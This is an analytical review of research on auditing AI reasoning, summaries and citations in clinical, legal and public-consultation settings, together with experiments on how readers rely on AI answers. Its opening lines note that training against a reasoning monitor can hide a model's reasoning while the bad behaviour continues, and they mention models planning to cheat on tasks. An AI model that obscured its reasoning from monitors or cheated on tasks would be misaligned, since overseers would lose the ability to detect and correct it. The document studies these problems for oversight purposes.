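Training can weaken monitorability. Dhoot and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning could obscure the reasoning without stopping the bad behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence supports each side for a different use. METR's tests are good evidence that a developer can often detect complicated reasoning, such as a plan to cheat on a task. When a doctor or lawyer uses a model, its answer is more likely to be swayed by something simple, such as the user's stated opinion or an earlier answer in the conversation. A model can follow either without writing out its reasoning, so Barez and colleagues' warning applies most strongly to the everyday professional use of displayed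 steps.

### Faithful steps and valid steps

A step can also be right or wrong regardless of how the system produced it. Even if the system produced the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism first and the steps afterwards, the doctor can still confirm that surgery raises the risk of clots and that the patient's calf is swollen. In a legal case, the displayed steps may accurately show that a model treated a judge's passing remark as a binding rule, but a lawyer would reject that step because such remarks aren't binding.

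A reasoning step is valid if it is true and supports the next step. Checking validity requires subject knowledge but no access to the model, so a professional can do it, and researchers can ask experts to do it on a larger scale.

### Flawed reasoning behind correct diagnoses

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, on 207 questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. A physician, usually from the relevant specialty, marked each part with the journal's explanation at hand.

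GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. Physicians scored 77.8% from memory, a difference that could be due to chance, and 95.2% when they could look things up. About 60 of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the recalled knowledge in 8.9%.

Some flaws matter more than others. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason to rule out an eye condition with a similar sign but a very different cause. A doctor who followed the same reasoning could easily misdiagnose the next patient.

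Only one physician marked each question in the main analysis. When a second physician marked 34 of them, agreement was moderate to substantial, with a kappa of 47% for image descriptions and 70% for reasoning. Jin and colleagues did not mark the physicians' own reasoning, so the study cannot show whether people who answer correctly have fewer flaws in their reasoning. GPT-4V is several generations old, so its rate should not be applied to current models.

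Physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's reasoning. The rank correlation was 92%, but across only nine specialties. If this pattern holds more widely, displayed steps are least useful to the clinicians who most need help.

### REACT: comparing steps with expert reasoning

Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Transparent Reasoning in Large Language Models for Accountable Critical Tasks*, used much longer material. Their test, REACT, expands their 2024 conference paper and includes models released up to early 2025. REACT contains 511 clinical notes covering 25 diseases and 86 Chinese criminal judgments covering eight offences. Nine physicians annotated the notes and three senior experts checked the annotations, while master's students in law annotated the judgments. For each case, the annotators listed the observations that mattered, what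 each supported, and why.

A model has to reach the diagnosis or verdict and list its own observations and reasons. The strictest score is:

observations where both the reason and the conclusion it supports match the experts' ÷ all observations listed by the experts or the model

Suppose the experts list eight findings for a patient with heart failure and the model lists ten, with six in common, which makes twelve different findings in all. If the model also matches the experts' reason and conclusion for three of the six, it scores 3/12, or 25%.

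With an expert-made diagram of the diagnostic process to follow, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the exact diagnosis in 57.5% of the clinical cases but scored only 14.8% on this measure. GPT-4o had the highest score, 17.9%. Scores on the legal cases were much lower.

Chen, Wang and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it tests whether the steps agree with experts, not whether they produced the answer. It is also an imperfect test of validity, because a model loses marks for including a relevant finding that the experts left out or for reaching the right diagnosis by another sound route. The scores show that a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that a model reasoned as a specialist would, but they do not show that more than 80% of the reasoning was wrong.

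In one case, GPT-4o diagnosed heart failure when the patient's record supported only suspected heart failure. Its reasoning steps relied on a raised blood marker and mildly reduced pumping function, and gave too little weight to reassuring findings such as a stable heart tracing. A cardiologist reading these steps could see which findings the model had relied on and decide whether they were enough for the diagnosis.

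### Newer audits in medicine and law

Some newer tests grade the individual steps. *Automating expert level medical reasoning evaluation* provides 500 difficult medical questions with expert-written step-by-step reasoning, which a model judge uses as a reference. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examines medical models trained on another model's written reasoning. As its title indicates, such training can improve the answers and make the reasoning worse. A model judge labels each step correct, wrong or unsure, and the error rate is the share of wrong steps after the unsure ones are excluded. If seven steps are correct, two are wrong and one is unsure, the rate is 2/9, or 22%.

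The judge in that audit is instructed to ignore how confident the wording sounds, which should keep a fluent style from raising a step's rating. But because the judge sees only one step at a time, it cannot detect when a true statement is irrelevant to the conclusion or when the model skipped a necessary step.

Legal reasoning is harder to mark in this way, because a judgment can state each rule correctly and still apply the wrong one. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares model answers with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A grader records whether each of four steps occurs and separately scores its thoroughness from one to five. An answer that deals with a required step in one empty sentence gets credit for including it but a low score for thoroughness.

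In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), human examiners assessed several models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had access to many earlier cases, while the human candidates relied on memory. No model produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right legal provisions, but the examiners rated the models' style and language very highly. According to the study, this combination could give non-experts a false sense of legal correctness.

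### What a clinician, a lawyer and a developer can learn

A clinician can use the steps as a list of findings to compare with the patient. If a step mentions a stable heart tracing, she can look at the tracing. Her own opinion may have affected the answer even if the steps don't mention it. A better check is to ask again in a new conversation without giving her opinion, though the answer may also vary by chance. If the answer changes, she should work through the diagnosis herself.

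A lawyer can check the rule and its application separately. For a deadline, she would look up the number of days in the statute, confirm the starting date in the court record, and count. These checks may miss an exception that the steps never mention, and a well-organised argument is not evidence that no exception exists.

A developer with access to the raw reasoning can learn things that neither of them can. He can add a senior colleague's opinion to several hundred past cases, count how many answers change, and see how often the reasoning mentions the opinion. To compare two versions of a product, he should use the same judge and the same hints for both, since either can change the rate considerably. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body for large AI developers, recommends that companies use monitorability as a key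 measure when deciding whether to deploy a model. A hospital or law firm that buys the product could ask for the developer's test results, along with the error rate for individual steps in its own field.

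## Audits of summaries for distortion and omission

Suppose a patient tells her doctor about a cough, mentions that penicillin once gave her a rash, and says that she doesn't smoke. An AI tool turns a recording of the visit into a note. If the note lists her as a smoker, a checker can compare that sentence with the transcript and find the error. If the note leaves out the rash, every sentence in it may still be true, so the checker has to read the whole transcript, notice the rash and decide that it matters.

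This makes a summary harder to audit than a citation, where the checker starts from one claim and reads one passage.

### Clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, checked AI-written clinical notes for hallucinations and omissions. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from 25 primary care consultations, in 18 experiments with different prompts and software. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it, and a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

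| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

The notes Asgari and colleagues studied had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a doctor who signs such notes unchecked is more likely to let through a serious omission than a serious hallucination. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm because a larger share of them were major, but this shows only that a given hallucination is more likely to be serious than a given omission.

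The two percentages are hard to compare because they have different denominators. The 3.45% omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultation, including greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note. If only a third of the sentences were clinically relevant, the notes would have left out about 10% of what mattered. The 1.47% hallucination rate can also make the problem seem smaller than it is. If each of the 191 hallucinations were in a different note, 42% of the notes would contain one.

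Both rates are averages across good and bad versions of the software. In one experiment, GPT-4 first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes written this way had 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, while a version that skipped the list had 4 major hallucinations and 24 major omissions. Of the two best versions, one had 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other had 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. A hospital should therefore ask for the error rates of the exact version it is buying.

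Asgari and colleagues say their best versions made fewer errors than doctors, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. One of these versions averaged about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note, so the claim holds even when minor errors are included. The comparison is loose, because the earlier study used different reviewers and may have counted errors differently. Asgari and colleagues all list the company Tortus AI as an affiliation, and some of the prompts came from their own product.

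Other medical audits have found very different hallucination rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found rates of 23% to 25% for reports on a procedure to remove clots after a stroke. The most common error was putting the blood vessel on the wrong side of the body. A doctor could catch this quickly by checking the original report, but it could be dangerous if missed.

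Doctors in some studies rate whole summaries instead of counting errors. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the model's summaries averaged 4.00 out of 5 for completeness, and the physicians' averaged 4.16. These averages are close, but an average can hide the few summaries with serious gaps. Of the ratings for the model's summaries, 8% were only 2 out of 5, compared with 2% for the physicians'.

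### VeriFact and the patient record

Having two doctors check every summary is too expensive. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates part of the work for summaries of hospital stays. A model splits the summary into statements. For each statement, software retrieves related facts from the patient's record, up to 50 in the best versions, and the model checks whether they support it. In one example, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 statements as supported. It rejected a claim that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since according to the record they had done so for a procedure.

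To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, one clinician would need more than an hour to check the 30 statements in the example.

The table shows agreement for summaries written by a model. The final label was the clinicians' majority vote, with further review if all three disagreed.

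| Unit checked | Clinicians with one another | Best version of VeriFact with the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a majority vote removes many individual errors, so a clinician would probably also agree with the final label more often than with a colleague.

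Agreement was high partly because most of the statements were sound. For single claims that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported, agreement fell to 34%. If one of three clinicians objects to a claim and the other two accept it, one of the three possible pairs agrees, which is 33%. So an objection typically came from one clinician alone.

VeriFact does not check for omissions, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. A summary that left out the penicillin rash could pass with every statement supported. VeriFact also treats the record as true, so an old misdiagnosis that staff had copied from note to note would count as support.

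### Summaries that broaden a study's findings

An omission can also make the remaining text misleading. A trial found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Without the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, the finding sounds much broader. This kind of omission is easier to catch than the missing rash, because a checker can compare the sentence with the study and see that it overstates the finding.

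The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- stated a result in the present tense
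- recommended an action

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one when the prompt only asked for a summary, and when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
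| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that three of the newer models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. They calculated these figures by subtracting the 20 original abstracts from the number of generalised summaries. The accuracy prompt increased overgeneralisation for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some of the counted changes are trivial. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated". Few doctors would treat a patient differently because of the change of tense. The rates therefore measure how often the wording became broader, and the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor is probably lower.

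Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with the expert summaries for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. For example, if 30 of the 100 human summaries contained broad generalisations, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply that about 68 in every 100 of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. The expert summaries are also a high standard for comparison, and summaries from a university press office might contain more generalisations.

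Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries were generalised, twice as many as among the abstracts. With so few abstracts, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five newer models change how certain a single sentence sounds when they reword it. Another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain. In one radiology report, lung disease was a possible explanation for a finding, but the reworded version gave it as the cause. The models changed the certainty in 24% to 38% of cases when they paraphrased radiology sentences, and in 44% to 75% when they rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to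 lower it.

Small changes can also build up when software summarises a text in several stages. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased the medical sentences, 20% sounded more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

These rates depend on a subjective judgement. The people who rated a sample of the pairs agreed only weakly with one another, scoring about 25% on a measure similar to kappa. The model judge followed the average human opinion somewhat better than a typical rater did.

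LLaMA 3.3 70B did worst in both studies, but the studies had conflicting results on whether making word choice less random helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the likeliest next word, which is nearly the same setting, increased distortion. A hospital or ministry should test the setting on its own documents before relying on it.

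### Submissions and public consultations

In a trial in early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, compared a model's summaries with those by staff. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the model Llama2-70B summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. It had to focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, and cite page numbers.

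Riotact (2024) reported that reviewers who did not know AI had written any of the summaries gave the human ones roughly twice the marks. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* quotes the finding that AI summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check them or because the originals presented the information better. The comparison covered only five submissions and used an old model, so it is a poor guide to current tools, but hiding the authorship made it fairer.

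The British government's Consult tool has the narrower task of drafting a list of themes from the responses to a public consultation, then assigning themes to each response. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of how the tool works, describes intermediate steps that merge similar themes and remove wording that takes a side.

Evaluators scored the assigned themes with F1. Suppose a response to the plan to close rural post offices says, "I don't drive, and my mother can't get her wheelchair on the bus." Consult assigns the themes "travel" and "job losses". A reviewer removes "job losses" and adds "disability access". The score for this response is:

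F1 = 2 × shared themes ÷ (2 × shared themes + themes only the tool chose + themes only the reviewer chose) = 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5

The table shows results from three real consultations.

| Consultation | Responses | F1 | Other measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | 2,000 | 0.76 | Reviewers changed nothing for 60% of responses |
| Independent Water Commission | over 50,000 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 83% agreement with people, compared with 55% between two human teams |
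| Department for Work and Pensions, disability benefits | 87,738 reviewed | 0.816 | Reviewers changed nothing for 73% of responses; two reviewers chose identical themes for 65% |

For the Water Commission, the size of Consult's lead over human reviewers depends heavily on the measure. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports 83% against 55%, a gap of 28 percentage points. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives an F1 of 0.74 between human reviewers, and by that measure Consult led by only 0.05 to 0.08. Both measures support the modest conclusion that Consult sorts responses about as consistently as a second official would.

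The scores may be somewhat too high. Reviewers seem to have started from Consult's themes, judging by the figures for unchanged responses in *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* for Scotland and in the UK government's evaluation for the benefits consultation. Keeping a doubtful theme is easier than replacing it. In Scotland, the median review took 23 seconds, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. A stricter test would have reviewers choose themes before seeing the tool's.

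Human checking was also lighter in the larger exercise. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) reported that Scottish staff reviewed all 2,000 responses by hand. For the Water Commission, experts spent 22 hours on more than 50,000 responses. At 23 seconds each, they could have checked about 3,400 responses in that time, or 7%.

These measures are weakest at detecting rare but important omissions. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) found that Consult and expert reviewers ranked the themes almost identically. But suppose twelve of the 4,000 responses about post offices point out that the ministry has overlooked a legal duty to disabled people, and the tool files all twelve under "travel". The ranking and the average F1 would barely change, but the ministry could lose in court. An official could reduce this risk by reading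 every response from organisations with legal or specialist knowledge, regardless of how the tool sorted it.

### Court judgments and asylum interviews

A legal summary can get every name and date right and still reverse the outcome. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on judicial work in South Korea, gives an example from a Supreme Court case about a mortgage. The Court held the contract void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions, rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. The model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Court agreed with the appeal court and capacity depended on something like a fixed IQ score. A lawyer might find this plausible, since IQ does come up in disputes about capacity. *TriBench-Ko* also describes summaries that get the general direction of the ruling right but omit material parts. These examples don't show how often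 models fail in these ways.

The British Home Office piloted a tool for a related task, summarising asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims. These transcripts can run to 50 pages. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had missing information.

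The Home Office does not say how many of these summaries had errors and how many had gaps, or how serious the problems were. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, adds that nobody outside the department knows whether the failures were more common for particular nationalities, languages or complex cases. Only 26 officials answered a survey about the remaining summaries, and 23% of them (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries.

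To keep the pilot simple, the designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search up to 50 pages for its source. References would have made that check faster, but not the search for omissions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries of product reviews and news material matched the beginning of the source slightly better than the rest. An official with time to reread only part of the transcript might therefore start with the middle and the end, though asylum interviews may not follow the same pattern.

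The tool became operational in April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). Asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. He did not mention checking each summary before use, which specialists had done in the pilot.

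The applicant is probably the person best placed to notice that a summary leaves out part of her account. But the Home Office does not share the tools' output with applicants, according to lawyers whose legal opinion was reported by EIN, an immigration law site. The lawyers also understood that it does not tell applicants it is using AI.

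## Controlled experiments on readers

Audits measure how often AI answers are wrong or badly supported, but not whether readers would notice. To test this, researchers show people answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong, vary what appears beside each answer, and record which answers people accept. They assign the versions at random, so a consistent difference in acceptance probably comes from the versions rather than from differences between the people who saw them.

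### Explanations and sources beside the same answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a made-up AI system. The researchers did not tell participants that half of Theta's answers were wrong. An answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each form.

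Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean the supporting details a chatbot normally gives, whether or not they reflect how it reached the answer. The last column below is the average of participants' accuracy on right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
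| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the statistical model, an explanation multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.8. Sources were more useful, since acceptance rose by 6 percentage points for right answers and fell by 10 for wrong ones. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. People accepted wrong answers that had both an explanation and sources almost as often as wrong answers that had neither.

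Acceptance of wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer to these questions often seemed more plausible than the right one, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

The best form also depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept accepting answers at these rates, adding an explanation to the sources would make readers more accurate overall when the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. If an AI gave 1,000 answers and 900 were right, readers with sources alone would accept 68 wrong answers and reject 239 right ones. With an explanation as well, they would accept 77 wrong answers and reject 181 right ones. A law firm might still prefer sources alone, because a rejected right answer means some extra research, while an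 accepted wrong one may end up in a court filing.

Of the 308 participants, 189 (61%) never clicked on a source in the four tasks that offered them, and only 45 clicked in all four. When people did click, they spent an average of 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked, 24.2% if they ignored the sources, and 19.5% if there were none. Some of this difference may reflect the kind of person who clicks.

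People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the researchers had found the sources relevant and generally accurate. Of every 100 people who saw a wrong answer with sources, about 73 accepted it, and about 57 of those 73 had not opened any source.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This comparison is rough because it rests on three questions, but it suggests that many readers would miss a conflict like the one in DeepSeek-R1's answer about the woman who refused insulin.

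### Trust in irrelevant citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. For some participants, the software replaced the relevant links with links from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about cooking.

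In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Their regression casts doubt on their claim that even random citations raised trust. Having any citation added 0.394 points and having a random one subtracted 0.268, so a random citation added only about 0.13 points overall, a third of the gain from a relevant one. Each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

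The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten of them. This makes all the differences look more certain than they are. A safer conclusion is that people trusted answers with irrelevant citations about as much as answers with none, or more. This still suggests that readers can't be relied on to notice bad citations.

Few participants looked closely enough to notice when a citation was random. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation number, which revealed the web address. This happened for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and some of those movements may have been accidental. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Answers with a checked random citation had an average rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. Participants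 who uncovered a random link did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less.

People may check an answer because they already doubt it, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the lower ratings. The ratings therefore don't show that checking reduces trust.

### How sources can raise trust and reduce errors

The two experiments measured different things, so their results are compatible. Kim and colleagues recorded which answers people accepted and found that sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones. Those sources usually contained enough accurate information to expose a wrong answer. Ding and colleagues found that citations made people more trusting, but they asked only how much people trusted an answer and did not test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

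Sources also made Kim and colleagues' participants more confident in their own answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Others wrote that they rejected an answer because it conflicted with the linked page.

A citation can therefore reassure people who don't open it and help people who do. Which effect matters more depends on how many people open it and what they find. Suppose an AI tells the tenant that he has 28 days to appeal and links to the statute, which says 21. Reading the statute would show him the right deadline, but if he doesn't read it, the link may only make him more confident in the wrong one. If the link leads to the outdated leaflet instead, reading it won't help him. Kim and colleagues warn that junk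 sources could make over-reliance worse, but their experiment did not test this.

### Evidence on the same screen

Kim and colleagues' participants had to follow a link to read a source. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) removed that step in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The screen showed the verdict, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show evidence documents. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. Instead of an explanation, a third group received a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

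Participants could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. By contrast, 61% of participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a source. Convenience probably explains some of the difference, but the task may too, because participants had to decide whether a verdict was ready to publish. In early trials, people had focused so much on the evidence that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI's verdict.

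Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when given an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when given an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% when given neither, but these differences could be due to chance. The explanations did reduce reading, as 83% of participants without one opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one.

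The 35.7% cannot be fairly compared with the much higher rates at which Kim and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers, because participants here could ask for more research without penalty, while Kim and colleagues' participants had to choose an answer. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance. It better supports the claim that people will read a source if it is short and already in front of them.

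Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results. Many participants complained about this, and some looked for other signs of reliability. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers". A legal or medical tool should show readers its sources, because a passage from a current statute and one from an old leaflet can look equally precise.

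### The full document, a few passages or a model's explanation

Professional documents are usually much longer than those shown in that experiment, so a tool has to select what to show the reader. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three options. They gave 162 participants 15 pieces of information that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% were wrong, and the researchers had created these by asking a model for plausible but incorrect answers.

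Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the last read an explanation written by a model. The researchers told this last group that a different AI would check the answer, but they had asked that model to justify it. Even so, its explanation sometimes gave reasons against a wrong answer.

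| What the reader could open | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.08). Judged by accuracy and speed alone, the explanation seems worthwhile, because it saved almost half the time and accuracy was only about five percentage points lower.

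But overall accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. The published averages make it possible to estimate each separately. Let A be the share of all answers that readers accepted, C their accuracy, x the share of wrong answers they accepted, and y the share of right answers they accepted. If 30% of the answers are wrong, then:

A = 0.7y + 0.3x

C = 0.7y + 0.3(1 − x)

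Subtracting the second line from the first removes y and gives:

x = ½ × (1 + (A − C) / 0.3)

The table applies this formula to the published averages. Its figures are approximate because they assume that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

| What the reader could open | Calculation | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Right answers rejected (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | ½ × (1 + (0.715 − 0.857) / 0.3) | 26% | 9% |
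| Three passages | ½ × (1 + (0.647 − 0.831) / 0.3) | 19% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | ½ × (1 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.3) | 60% | 2% |

Readers given the model's explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers, over twice the share accepted by readers given the full article. When Irons and colleagues compared the groups on wrong answers alone, the explanation group did significantly worse than both of the others. Its overall accuracy was similar to theirs only because it hardly ever rejected a right answer.

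In the formula for the cost of delegating a task to AI, φ(s) is the chance that a check catches an error. By these estimates, φ(s) was about 74% with the full article, 81% with the passages and 40% with the explanation. Replacing the passages with the explanation saved about eight seconds per answer but halved the chance of catching an error.

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if the AI made fewer mistakes. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and readers behave as they did here. Readers with the explanation would judge about 95% of the answers correctly, compared with 90% for readers with the full article. But they would accept about 30 of the 50 wrong answers, compared with 13 for readers with the full article and 10 for readers with the passages. A hospital that compared these options by counting correct judgements would choose the explanation, even though readers would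 accept the most wrong answers with it.

The explanation group also put more trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the passage group. All three groups trusted the supporting material about equally. One possible reason is that readers given an explanation already had a judgment in front of them, while readers given passages had only the relevant text and still had to decide for themselves.

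Irons and colleagues separated short facts, such as a location, from answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. For short facts, the type of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For the longer answers, readers with the full article were more accurate than readers with the explanation, and possibly more accurate than readers with the passages. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is plausible because three paragraphs may not contain everything a list needs.

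The same difficulty is likely to affect linked summaries, such as those in *Traceable Text*, a design that connects parts of a generated summary to the source text. Links to three responses can't confirm a claim about what "most respondents" to a consultation want.

### A score for explanations that expose errors

A vendor might hope that explanations will get better at exposing errors as models improve. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this with a measure they call balanced verifiability. A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the justification. A rater then judges the same answer with the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups, and the score is the average of the raters' accuracy in each group once they have the justification:

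v_bal = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

| Term | Answers it covers | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| v_FP | wrong answers that looked right without the justification | 40% |
| v_TN | wrong answers that looked wrong without it | 80% |
| v_FN | right answers that looked wrong without it | 70% |
| v_TP | right answers that looked right without it | 90% |

In the example, the score is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.7. The equal weights keep a reader from scoring well by always agreeing with the AI. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is 90% accurate, but the four terms are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the balanced score is 0.5.

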